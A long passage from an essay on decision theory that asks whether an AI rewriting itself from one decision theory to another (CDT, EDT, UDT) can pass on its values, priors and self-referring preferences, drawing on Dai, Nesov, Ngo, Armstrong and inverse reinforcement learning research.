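A UDT agent with this ranking pays. A CDT agent could have the same ranking and still refuse after seeing heads, because it takes the tails history as fixed. The two agents disagree about which pairs they can bring about, so the ranking could pass from one to the other unchanged.

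The ranking also includes the equal weights on heads and tails, which earlier sections counted as part of the prior. These weights can express how likely the agent thinks each history is, or how much it cares about each. An AI that copied the whole ranking into a UDT successor would therefore pass on the original weights too, without copying its prior separately.

Dai thought this format could represent any conceivable preference, except those about universes that no program can compute. The complete list is infinite, so a real agent would need a compressed description of its ranking. Dai also admitted that the format seemed useless for deciding how to combine different people's preferences.

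Nesov doubted that histories of the universe were a good foundation, because nobody will ever know its laws for certain. Dai replied that if every program counts as a world, there is no uncertainty about the laws of the whole collection. The agent is still uncertain about which programs contain it, but he thought decision theory could already handle that. His reply shows how the format handles unknown physics, but it assumes that everything of value occurs in some computation, which Nesov did not accept as a starting point.

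### Fixed values and different algorithms

Based on his diagnosis of Son of CDT, Nesov proposed in 2016 to give every instance of an agent the same definition of values but let their decision algorithms differ. The instances might exist at different times or in different possible worlds. They would cooperate as unrelated agents do, without relying on being alike.

UDT, by contrast, coordinates the instances by having them all run the same decision process, much as identical copies can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nesov observed that this breaks down easily. If one instance has an hour to think and another has a week, or if they are working on different tasks, their decision processes are no longer the same. The decision processes of a predecessor and successor with different decision theories differ even more.

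Suppose the AI in the mugging replaces its decision theory only if the coin lands heads. The new program would then have to give up $10 for the old program to receive $100 in the tails world. Both programs count the $100 as a gain because they share values, but the new one will pay only if its own decision theory connects its payment with Omega's.

Nesov took it as known that unrelated agents can cooperate in a very wide range of situations. Dai replied that this seemed possible to him, but asked how anyone knew it was true. The proposal depends on the answer, because unless different algorithms can cooperate reliably, letting them differ would give up the coordination that UDT provides.

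Nesov also said he did not know how to write the definition of values. It has to guide choices in unrelated situations, including worlds with different physical laws and cases where an agent doesn't know the laws of its own world. It also has to assign value to all the other situations, so that an agent in one situation has a reason to cooperate with agents in others. He thought each requirement was fairly straightforward on its own, but said he was utterly confused about how to meet them together.

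Values that guide an agent in whatever world it is in can conflict with values that cover all worlds at once. "Follow the local instructions", for example, would guide an agent in almost any world but give it no reason to care about other worlds. "Let as many people as possible live well" applies to every world, but an agent whose world contains nothing that clearly counts as a person would not know what to do.

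### Values about acts and algorithms

The definitions so far work best for an agent that cares about how the world turns out. An AI that wants more people to be alive has a direct reason to build a successor that wants the same, because such a successor will probably keep more people alive. An AI with a rule against committing murder has no such automatic reason, because building a machine is not murder. It could obey its own rule and still build a successor without that rule, if doing so helped with its other goals.

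Disgust works similarly. A person who hates picking up insects may be content to hire someone who doesn't mind, or to build a robot for the job. They might even be glad to lose the disgust if it got in the way of something important. Their aversion is to picking up insects themselves, so they can accept a successor that lacks it.

Rules about conduct need not always disappear. People usually hold someone responsible for what they build. A man who builds a robot to kill his friend is not a good friend, even though the robot pulls the trigger. An AI that viewed responsibility this way would object to a murderous successor. A designer can also restate some rules as conditions that the world must meet at all times. For example, an AI that wants a person to have power eventually might imprison them now, gather power for itself, and hand it over later. If it instead wants the person to keep power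 continuously, imprisoning them defeats the goal at once, and a successor with the same goal would see this too.

Dai's format can express values about acts, since an execution history records who did what as well as how things ended. But changing an agent's decision theory can change what counts as doing something. A CDT agent would apply the rule "never bring about a death" to the causal effects of its acts. An FDT agent might also count deaths brought about by its copies, because it reasons as if it sets their output as well as its own. The same rule would then forbid different things before and after the change. To preserve the original meaning, the predecessor would have to add "by causal means" to the rule, which would make part of CDT part of the successor's values.

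An agent may also care which algorithm it runs. Usually this is because some algorithms serve its other goals better, but it may also care about the computation itself. Suppose an AI predicts how people will respond to its plans by simulating those people in great detail. If the simulated people can suffer, an AI that cares about suffering has a reason to prefer a successor that predicts by some other method, even if a successor that kept the simulations would always act the same way. A purely behavioural notion of preference can't distinguish between these successors. Nesov's agreement definition can, because it covers what an agent should think as well as what it should do.

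An AI can value using a particular decision theory for its own sake. Suppose an AI values running CDT as much as it values $2,000,000. It would refuse to become an FDT agent to win $1,000,000 from a future predictor, although an ordinary CDT agent would write a successor that takes one box. Problems that are fair in dollars are unfair by this AI's own standards, because its total reward depends on how it reasons. The arguments that a CDT agent would abandon CDT and that FDT is stable were made for fair problems, so they no longer apply. One can still state the AI's values in full, but the description has to mention CDT.

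### When the utility function is itself in question

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has questioned the assumption that an agent has a settled utility function to pass on, in a criticism of UDT2, a version of UDT. Under UDT2, an agent in epistemic state Y goes back to an earlier state X, in which it knew less, and spends a short time finding the policy P that maximises its utility function U, as judged from X. It then does what P prescribes for Y.

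The earlier agent has less information and less time to think, yet it uses the current agent's utility function. Ngo finds this suspicious, because it is hard to see how an agent could know what it cares about if it goes back so far that it no longer knows who or where it is.

One repair would be to make the policy depend on the utility function the agent later turns out to have. The earlier agent would then have to weigh the utility functions it might end up with against each other, and there is no standard way to do that. Ngo next considered having the agent choose the policy P together with a procedure V for learning values from experience. He first suggested picking the pair for which P does best according to V, but dropped the idea. One problem is that the agent could choose a V that almost anything satisfies. Ngo concluded that the agent must choose both P and V using an earlier set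 of preferences, including preferences about how its values should develop.

Ngo expects P and V to be inseparable in practice. If he is right, an AI's beliefs, ways of acting and ways of learning what it values develop together. Copying "the utility function" into a successor would then copy only what the AI valued at the time, and the successor might learn different values than the original would have from the same later experience.

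One reply is to treat U as an unknown quantity that the agent wants to maximise, with V supplying observations of it. UDT can then proceed as before, but someone still has to choose V at the start, so the reply only moves the difficulty to the choice of V. Nesov answered that UDT2 was designed for agents whose preferences never change and are separate from their knowledge. Ngo's question doesn't arise for such agents, but it does for an AI that is still working out what it wants, and a change of decision theory could interrupt that process.

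Ngo also gave an example in which an agent's behaviour hides its values. In one world lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and in another the reverse is true. In the lollipop world, a paperclip-maximiser meets a lollipop-maximiser that has committed to handing over its resources in the paperclip world if the paperclip-maximiser does the same here. Suppose the resources can make 100 of the easy item or one of the hard one, and the prior gives each world a probability of one half. Agreeing to the exchange is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1 = 49.5 paperclips in expectation, so a UDT agent hands over everything. To anyone watching only the lollipop world, the agent would seem to care about lollipops.

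In 2025, a LessWrong commenter drew a more radical conclusion from such cases. The usual argument for having a utility function is that it keeps an agent's decisions consistent with each other. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X will pay a little for each exchange and end up poorer, with the same item it started with. But an updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, which determines everything it does afterwards. The commenter saw no reason why such an agent's preferences should take the form of expected utility, since it has no other decisions to be consistent with.

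For example, an updateless agent might rank policies by their worst result. In the counterfactual mugging it would refuse to pay, because paying risks a loss of $10 and refusing risks nothing, even though the expected utility of paying is $45 higher. But nobody can lead it into an inconsistent series of trades, because its one policy already covers every trade it will be offered.

On this view, a CDT agent that becomes updateless may lose its reason for having the kind of preference it is trying to pass on. The successor can still keep the preference. If the predecessor writes a program that chooses its policy by expected utility, the program will do so whether or not a consistency argument supports it. The argument matters more for a successor that can reconsider its own values, since it might find no reason to keep them in that form. The commenter was also tempted to doubt updatelessness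 instead, because some consistency among an agent's separate acts seems desirable in its own right.

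## Values that refer to oneself or to future experience

Dai's ranking of execution histories suits an agent that cares only about how the world goes. People also care about which person in the world they are. They want their own pain to stop, and they dread or look forward to what they expect to feel. Such values are indexical, meaning they refer to "me", "here" or "now". Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, they want different things even though they express their belief in the same words.

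An AI that wants "my reward" to be high cannot pass on this preference by copying the words, because the successor will then pursue its own reward. If the AI instead writes "the reward of the program that was running on Monday", the successor will try to increase its predecessor's reward, but only while that program exists, and a self-rewrite deletes it.

### Making copies before the torture

Values about what an agent expects to experience next are even harder to translate. A UDT agent compares the histories that would follow from each policy, without anticipating its own experiences or working out which of several copies it will turn out to be. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), a post about puzzles that arise when minds can be copied, Dai wrote that many human preferences concern anticipated experience, and that there is "no obvious way" to map them onto UDT.

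As an example, he asks whether someone who faces torture in an hour should first make as many copies of themselves as they can, given that the copies will escape the torture.

Suppose the torture has a utility of −100 and an uneventful hour has a utility of 0. With no copies, the person's expected utility is −100. If they make nine copies and consider themselves equally likely to end up as any of the ten people, their expected utility is 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10. With 99 copies, it is −1. Someone who chooses by anticipation should therefore make as many copies as possible, although one person will still suffer the full torture.

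A UDT agent compares a history that contains one tortured person with a history that contains the same person and nine others. Its utility function has to specify how to combine their experiences:

| How the utility function treats copies | No copies | Nine copies |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up everyone's experience | −100 | −100 |
| Averages everyone's experience | −100 | −10 |
| Counts only the original body | −100 | −100 |

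An agent that averages will make the copies, but the other two have no reason to. If an uneventful hour were worth +1, an agent that adds would also want copies, but it would want them just as much without the threat of torture.

The person's original preference doesn't determine which row is right. Until copying becomes possible, everyone has only one future self, and the sum or average of a single number is that number. The three utility functions therefore agree about every situation the person has been in, so their past choices give no evidence for one over another. Someone has to pick a row before a UDT successor can act.

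Averaging looks like the natural choice because it gives the same −10 as anticipation did, but the two can differ when the number of copies depends on chance. In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011), Armstrong considers someone who holds a lottery ticket with million-to-one odds and has arranged for a trillion copies of themselves to experience the win if the ticket wins. If the holder spreads anticipation over all their possible future selves, weighting each by its chance of existing, the winners together get a weight of a million and the single loser gets about one. The holder should then confidently expect to see a win.

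An agent that averages within each history gains nothing from this arrangement, because the winning history still has a probability of one in a million. An agent that sums within each history would value the ticket at a million times the value of one person's win. The holder agrees with neither agent, because the holder divides by the total number of people in both histories. UDT scores each history separately and then weights the scores by probability, so in general it can't reproduce the holder's method.

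The holder could also start with the probability that the ticket wins, then divide that probability among the copies who would exist if it did. This gives a total chance of one in a million, which agrees with averaging. So it isn't clear what choice follows from anticipation alone once copies are involved.

Yudkowsky considers the view that two copies of the same computation have no more "weight of experience" than one. A trillion identical winners would then count as one. But he points out that a similar trick might still work if each copy looked at a slightly different scene.

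Dai's intuitions don't settle the weighting either. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, he imagines that humanity lives in a simulation running in 100 identical copies, and that the operators are short of money. They can keep one copy for certain, or accept a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. An agent that adds up the value of the copies is indifferent, since 0.01 × 100 = 1. Dai prefers to keep one copy for certain, which suggests that extra copies add little. Yet people care about dying even if copies of them survive in other possible worlds, and Dai knows of no theory that explains why the intuition about extra copies doesn't extend to that case.

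### Selfish agents that plan for their own copying

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

- Make its utility depend on its own perceptions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the reward signal it receives, works like this.
- Make its utility depend on the state of the world, and include a detailed description of the agent in its utility function from the start.
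- Let its utility function change as it learns. The agent begins by caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

In an example from the discussion of Dai's post, an agent that cares about its own perceptions is about to be copied. One of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, the agent thinks it is equally likely to become either copy. It expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units if the chooser keeps the pleasure and 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit if the chooser gives it away, so it wants the chooser to give it away. But once the copies exist, the chooser gets one unit by keeping the pleasure and nothing by giving it away, so it chooses to keep it.

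An exact copy of this agent fails the endorsement test, as the CDT agent's copy did in Newcomb's problem. Although the agent is selfish, it would rather turn itself into something that values both copies' pleasure equally. That successor would seem unselfish, because it would give up pleasure for the sake of someone else.

The agent that learns whom to care about has a similar problem. Suppose two people are about to wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room. The agent cares about both until it sees that its own room is red, and then it cares only about the person in the red room. If it rewrites itself before looking, its successor will always care about both people, but if it rewrites itself afterwards, its successor will care only about the one in the red room. The timing of the rewrite also mattered for Son of CDT, because the rewrite made permanent whatever the agent believed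 at the time.

Dai expects an AI of this kind to freeze its current values. A human might instead decide that narrowing their concern was a mistake and return to their earlier values. But someone who returns to the values they had before their first observation is no longer selfish. Dai also mentions that someone could keep the inconsistent decision theory because they value not having an alien one. He doesn't conclude which option is right.

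Including a description of the agent from the start avoids the inconsistency. Humans aren't born with such descriptions, but a designer could give one to an AI. A description fits every exact copy equally well, though, so the designer would still have to say how much each copy counts.

A pointer such as "whoever is running this program" is shorter than a full description. One commenter compared it to a number that stores a position in a computer file. Rewriting an AI on the same machine is like moving the whole computer, so the number still leads to the same data. Building a successor elsewhere is like copying only the number to another computer, where it leads to something else.

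One reply to Dai is that not caring about one's copies is a failure of rationality, because it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about them. That argument holds for an agent that has yet to be copied, but a copy that already knows it is the chooser gains nothing by committing.

### From a probability to a price

Armstrong's paper uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to show how much can depend on the weighting. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, she wakes on Monday only. On tails, she wakes on Monday, takes a potion that makes her forget Monday, and wakes again on Tuesday. She can't tell these awakenings apart.

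How likely should Beauty think tails is when she wakes? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she always knew she would wake and so has learned nothing. "Thirders" answer 2/3, giving heads the remaining third. They reason that she could be experiencing any of three equally likely awakenings, two of which follow tails.

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. A CDT agent considers only the coupon in front of it, which it values at £1 times the probability it assigns to tails. A halfer will therefore pay up to 50p and a thirder up to about 67p.

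Armstrong asks what Beauty would want on Sunday, using only the coin's ordinary probability of one half rather than the probability of tails when she wakes. Her later selves can't tell their situations apart, so they will all buy at £x or all refuse.

If she adds up their gains, the tails world counts double:

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive when x is below 2/3. If she treats the Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and averages their gains, the tails world counts once:

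½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x

This is positive when x is below 1/2. Adding gives the thirder's price and averaging gives the halfer's, although both use the same probabilities. Under the new theory, the two Beauties disagree about how to value people who share their memories, whereas under the old one they disagreed about what to believe.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which he describes as a version of UDT for such cases, extends this to agents that aren't identical. An agent looks for a link between its decision and another agent's that would hold if both believed it existed. It accepts the link if the other agent would too, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities.

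A CDT agent that pays 67p because it is a thirder therefore has to turn that belief into a value when it writes such a successor. If the agent's utility function doesn't refer to copies of itself, the successor can't work out what to pay from that function alone.

Copying the belief can also go wrong. Suppose the thirder switches from CDT to EDT, still gives tails a probability of 2/3, and cares about the total money. Buying a coupon is now evidence that she also buys one on the other awakening, if there is one. Her expected gain is ⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓ × x, which is positive when the price x is below 80p. She would therefore buy at 75p, even though on Sunday she would have expected doing so to lose her 12.5p on average. She would have to become a halfer to keep her old limit of 67p under EDT.

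Armstrong notes that an EDT halfer and a CDT thirder usually make the same decisions, so their behaviour alone doesn't reveal their beliefs or their decision theory. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) similarly reports that betting arguments generally favour thirders, but that some philosophers think halfers can resist these arguments, particularly by adopting EDT.

Selfishness doesn't settle the price either. Armstrong considers a variant in which a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails. Call the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that on heads each is equally likely to be the one who exists. Sleeping Beauty might care only about her own body, in which case she doesn't mind what happens to Snow White on heads:

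¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − 3x/4

She then pays up to 67p. If she instead counts any psychologically identical person as herself when that person is the only one who exists, she minds a loss to Snow White on heads, so the 0 becomes −x and she pays at most 50p. She is selfish in the everyday sense under either definition. Armstrong concludes that selfishness "is not a stable concept", because agents that can change their definition of it will have reason to do so.

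Even an agent that values an average must decide whom to include in it. If Beauty averages over only her own copies, she will pay at most 50p for a coupon. Including one bystander, who buys no coupon and has no stake in the coin, raises her limit to about 57p. With ten such bystanders it is about 65p, and it approaches 67p as the number grows.

### Replacing the values instead

Perhaps these values aren't worth preserving. Dai suggested in 2009 that anticipation and the sense of a continuous self are evolutionary adaptations, and that they will become harmful once minds can be copied. Human preferences evolved when minds couldn't be copied, so there was no selection pressure for them to make sense in such cases. On this view, an AI or a person moving to UDT should treat the missing weights as gaps to fill.

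One method Dai considered was to fill each gap with whichever preference would have the most evolutionary success. But success depends on which worlds are counted. For example, in a set of worlds where the winning lottery numbers always match the digits of pi, the most successful agents would be those that bet on pi. Choosing which worlds to count requires a weighting, which is what the method was meant to supply.

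Armstrong proposes replacing questions about anticipation with questions about trade-offs, such as whether someone would give up a chocolate bar now so that one of their copies could have two. Their answers could supply the weights UDT needs. But if they had no view about copies before being asked, the answers create a preference rather than reveal one.

Replacing a value is also different from passing it on. The person in Dai's example wanted to avoid torture. A successor that wants evolutionary success, or a high average across copies, may serve some purpose well, but not one its predecessor had. If the predecessor approves of the change, the successor passes the endorsement test, but this would show only that the predecessor was willing to give up its old preference, not that the preference survived.

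Yudkowsky objected that explaining anticipation away would feel like "a fake reduction". In the discussion of *The Anthropic Trilemma*, he said that even if he resolved to care only about future selves who win the lottery, and to count only them as himself, he would still wake up the next day and see the losing numbers. He also complained that UDT specifies what to do but not what to expect to see. Dai asked why that mattered, as long as an AI knew what to do. Yudkowsky answered that he cares what he sees next, so an AI acting for him has to care about it too.

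Dai himself was reluctant to switch to UDT. When another participant said that losing their thread of experience would amount to death, he agreed that he probably wouldn't want to give his up either, though he expected to make "some crazy decisions" without UDT once copying became possible. He suggested making one copy, having it switch to UDT before it starts running, and living an ordinary single life under its protection. As long as nobody copies the original person again, adding and averaging give the same answer about that person's future, so the copy can look after them without choosing between the two. Twelve years later, Dai said he knew of no significant progress on the puzzle.

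## Why copying a utility function may not copy a preference

When Sleeping Beauty changed her decision theory, she could keep paying the same price for her coupons only by turning a belief about the coin into a value about her other selves. Agents whose values are not about themselves can face a similar problem. An agent's choices depend on its probabilities and utilities together, so two agents can make all the same choices even if their probabilities and utilities differ. Nobody needs to tell them apart while they keep the same decision theory, but if they both change to a new one, they may start to choose differently from each other.

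### What choices reveal about beliefs and values

A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms, there is some probability function P and some utility function U for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. One axiom is that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem is the best known of this kind for agents who must supply their own probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that, in Savage's theory, a state is a feature of the world that the agent can't control, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. Going out without an umbrella gives a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't. The agent must have preferences over all such acts, including some that nobody could carry out,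 such as one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. If the preferences meet Savage's axioms, the probability function P is unique, and the utility function U is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

An AI's preferences determine a unique probability function P only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. The textbook chapter *State independence* calls such constant outcomes a key element of Savage's method. Without this assumption, someone who knew all of the AI's preferences might not be able to work out which P and utility function U to give a successor.

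Suppose a woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $100 if it stays dry. If $100 is worth the same to her in any weather, she must think the probability of rain is 1/2. But if money is worth twice as much to her when it rains, perhaps because she needs a taxi, she must think the probability is 1/3, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. She would choose the same tickets in both cases, so Savage's method would give a probability of 1/2 in both.

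Savage weights each state by P(s) whatever the act, as causal decision theory (CDT) does. Joyce (1999) holds that causal decision theorists can build on Savage's theorem under certain conditions. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rests on a different theorem, which Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's theory. Jeffrey doesn't separate states from outcomes. His agent assigns a probability and a value to every proposition, including propositions about what it will do. Isaac Levi objected that probabilities for one's own acts make no sense, but Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that they do and that deliberation often needs them. In Jeffrey's theory, even a complete set of preferences doesn't determine a single P, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention.

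### Two descriptions of the same evidential agent

To see why, choose the zero of U so that its average over all possible worlds, weighted by P, is zero. Then pick a number c for which 1 + cU is positive in every world, and replace the pair (P, U) with:

P′ = P(1 + cU)

U′ = U / (1 + cU)

The new probabilities P′ still add up to 1, because U averages zero. In each world, P′ × U′ equals P × U, because P′ is P multiplied by 1 + cU and U′ is U divided by 1 + cU. An EDT agent values an act by adding up probability times utility over the worlds where it does that act, then dividing by the total probability of those worlds. The sum stays the same, but the total probability is multiplied by 1 + cV, where V is the act's old value. The new value is therefore V / (1 + cV), which is higher whenever V is higher, so the ranking of acts doesn't change.

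According to Samet and Schmeidler (2019), Bolker's axioms guarantee that a ratio of two measures can represent the agent's preferences. The replacement mixes some of the numerator into the denominator. In a 2009 post, *Bayesian utility*, Nesov pointed out that mixing probability and utility in this way changes no preferences, and concluded that there is nothing inherently "epistemic" about P. The two pairs also rank the agent's options identically after it updates on new evidence in the usual way.

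The following example is small enough to check by hand and is not from the literature. An agent can go Left or Right. The world is in state K1 or K2, and the agent's act does not affect which. Each of the four combinations of act and state has probability 1/4, and c = 0.5.

| Combination | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, K1 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.3875 | 0.710 |
| Left, K2 | 0.25 | −0.9 | 0.1375 | −1.636 |
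| Right, K1 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.2375 | −0.105 |
| Right, K2 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.2375 | −0.105 |

An EDT agent chooses Left on both pairs. On the first, Left is worth 0.1 and Right −0.1. On the second, Left is worth about 0.095 and Right about −0.105.

A CDT agent uses the overall probability of each state instead. On the first pair K1 and K2 each have a probability of 0.5, so CDT agrees with EDT that Left is worth 0.1 and Right −0.1. On the second pair K1 has a probability of 0.3875 + 0.2375 = 0.625, and CDT gives:

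Left: 0.625 × 0.710 + 0.375 × (−1.636) ≈ −0.170

Right: ≈ −0.105

So the CDT agent goes Right. If an EDT agent writes a CDT successor, the successor's choice depends on which of two equivalent descriptions it receives. The two acts tie at c = 0.4, and the successor goes Right for any larger permitted c.

The difference arises because, on the second pair, going Left is evidence for K1, whose probability is about 0.74 given Left and 0.5 given Right. An EDT agent counts this evidence in Left's favour, which makes up for the lower utilities in the last column. A CDT agent ignores it, so nothing makes up for those lower utilities. Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex*, which calls this kind of change Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, has a similar example in which the agent's choice of path becomes evidence about which world it is in. When a commenter asked how an act could be correlated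 with a hidden fact, Demski agreed that this was peculiar but said that it follows from the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms.

### Which description is the right one?

A designer can't always find the right description by requiring the states to be independent of the acts. This works in the example, since only c = 0 makes K1 equally likely given Left and given Right. But some acts are evidence for things they don't influence, as stroking a kitten was evidence of the parasite, and the requirement would remove these true correlations along with artificial ones. To tell them apart, the designer needs to know how the world works, and an EDT agent's ranking of its options doesn't contain that information.

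Another repair is to change the successor's causal beliefs as well. A commenter on Demski's post observed that the same rotation works for other decision theories if they replace probabilities given an act with probabilities given do(act). A CDT successor would go Left on the second pair if it believed that going Left *made* K1 74% likely. That belief would be false, since the act has no influence on K1. It would lead to the right choice here but could mislead the successor in other decisions.

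Demski notes that P is unique when there are outcomes of arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low utility. Any positive c then makes 1 + cU negative for some very bad outcome, and any negative c makes it negative for some very good one, so no rotation is possible. But if the agent has a best or a worst possible outcome, some choice of c remains.

How much this matters depends on what probabilities and utilities are. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew contrasts two views. On the "preference-first" view, only the preferences are psychologically real, and P and U just represent them. Both pairs in the example are then correct, and facts about the EDT agent don't determine what its CDT successor should do. On the "deliberative" view, an agent really has certain beliefs and values and uses them to work out and justify its preferences. One pair is then the agent's own, and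 a faithful successor should receive that pair. Joyce takes the deliberative view, at least about belief, and calls it wrong-headed to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of preference.

Pettigrew's own objection to the preference-first view is that people justify a preference by explaining what they think will happen and how much they would like it. An AI that could do the same would have something definite to pass on to its successor, provided its explanation matched how it actually chose.

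Moving from CDT to EDT raises a different problem. A CDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem whether it thinks the predictor is infallible or useless, so its choice doesn't show how strongly it thinks its act and the prediction are correlated. An EDT successor needs that estimate to choose.

### Probability as a measure of caring

For updateless decision theory (UDT), Dai has gone further and suggested that the prior may itself be a kind of value. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) he treats probabilities as weights on possible worlds and considers four accounts of what the weights mean:

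- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much I care about each.

Dai's main worry is that the weights are arbitrary. Before an agent has observed anything, its prior should express total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. One popular choice gives more weight to worlds that a short computer program can generate. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and an ignorant agent has no basis for choosing one. He leans towards the fourth account because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

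A commenter replied that if the weights are a matter of taste, one might as well care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai answered that people in fact also care about worlds where things could go badly, and want to act to improve them. He suggested that even someone convinced that all possible worlds exist would probably not put all their money into lottery tickets. The commenter conceded that this was a good point but still objected that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and had then experienced failure. This seemed to him like evidence about the world he lives in rather than a fact about his tastes.

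The objection is strong for an ordinary updating agent, whose probabilities are supposed to change with the evidence. A UDT agent's prior never does, which makes it look more like a value. Two UDT agents with the same U can respond differently to the counterfactual mugging, one paying because its prior gives tails a weight of 1/2 and the other refusing because its prior gives tails only 1/20. After both have seen the coin land heads, no further observation will resolve their disagreement.

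On Dai's reading, these agents want different things. Nesov concluded more generally in a 2009 post that the prior is "half of preference", so choosing a prior is part of stating one's values. A predecessor that copied U into a UDT successor and let it adopt some standard prior would then have copied only half of its preference. Someone who holds that probabilities are beliefs will say instead that the predecessor gave the successor the wrong beliefs, but will agree that U alone was not enough. In practice, the predecessor should copy P and U together. This preserves the choices of a successor with the same decision theory, but it doesn't solve the problem of Left and Right, where each description was already a complete pair.

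### Learning values from behaviour

Sometimes nobody has written down U. A designer who wants an AI to pursue human preferences, or those of an older system that nobody understands, may have to infer them from behavior.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward function R, which corresponds to U, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, irrationality and bias, so it would also contain the agent's decision theory. To infer the agent's preferences, an observer who knows the policy perfectly must find the pair (p, R) that produced it.

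Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. Consider an agent that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. One may suppose that it wants money and follows CDT, but these pairs fit as well:

- It wants nothing, and its planner outputs "both boxes" for any reward function.
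- It wants only to take both boxes, and it always does what it wants.
- It wants only to avoid taking both boxes, and it always does the opposite of what it wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation favours the silly pairs, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that generates a pair. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The pairs in the list need only a few instructions on top of the policy, so they are among the simplest that fit. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish an agent from one that wants exactly the opposite and gets every choice backwards, because the two descriptions differ only by a pair of minus signs.

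Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, and argue informally, that the pair people would call reasonable is more complex. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A reasonable description would have to specify how large this effect is, and for which goods and people. Which pair is simplest also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest name. They therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as swapping a sign are short.

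People can judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and hold that no amount of observed behaviour can supply them. An observer who assumes that an agent follows a particular decision theory is making a normative assumption.

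If that assumption is wrong, the error can be large. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is perfect, and an observer who assumes that everyone follows EDT sees a CDT agent take both boxes. Under EDT, the agent has accepted $1,000 when it could have had $1,000,000. If the observer is sure that the agent trusts the predictor, the observer must conclude that the agent values the act of taking both boxes at more than $999,000. A successor with these inferred values would still take both boxes. But if it were offered $500,000 to leave behind a box containing $1,000, with no predictor involved, it would refuse, although the original agent would have accepted.

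An observer who assumes CDT and sees an EDT agent take one box makes a much smaller mistake, because a dislike of box A worth a little over $1,000 would explain the choice. An observer who is unsure about the agent's beliefs could explain two-boxing as distrust of the predictor, without revising its estimate of the agent's values. The successor would then inherit a false belief that the predictor is unreliable, rather than a desire the original agent never had.

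### What happens when the assumption is wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistaken assumptions it can tolerate. They imagine an observer with unlimited data who picks a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if a given assumption were true, and ask whether this function must agree with the agent's real one. By a loose standard, the two functions agree if the same policies are best under both. By a strict standard, they must also rank all other policies in the same order.

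The paper tests three common assumptions about how an agent chooses. The first is that the agent always does what is best. If this is at all wrong, the observer can get the wrong answer, even on the loose standard. The second, called Boltzmann rationality, is that the agent chooses better acts more often but sometimes chooses worse ones. On the loose standard, this assumption still gives the right answer for any agent that does every act sometimes and its best acts most often. On the strict standard, it tolerates mistakes only about how noisy the agent's choices are. The third is that the agent trades reward against keeping its behaviour random. On the strict standard, this assumption tolerates mistakes only about how heavily the agent weighs one against the other.

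All three assumptions fail if the observer is wrong about how much the agent discounts the future or about what its actions lead to. For example, if an agent keeps pulling a lever that delivers pears, an observer who thinks it delivers apples will conclude that the agent wants apples.

The mistake about Newcomb's problem resembles the one about the lever. EDT and CDT disagree about what to expect if the agent takes both boxes, so an observer who assumes the wrong theory attributes the wrong expectations to the agent. Skalse and Abate's theorems don't directly cover this mistake, because they concern agents whose next situation depends on their current one and on what they do, with no predictors.

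Skalse and Abate also find that, under the standard assumptions, a learned reward function is not guaranteed to remain reliable in a new environment if the effects of acts or the discount rate change, even when the observer's assumption about the agent was correct. For example, if a door has always been locked, an agent's behaviour gives no information about how much it wants to be on the other side, but a more capable successor may be able to open the door.

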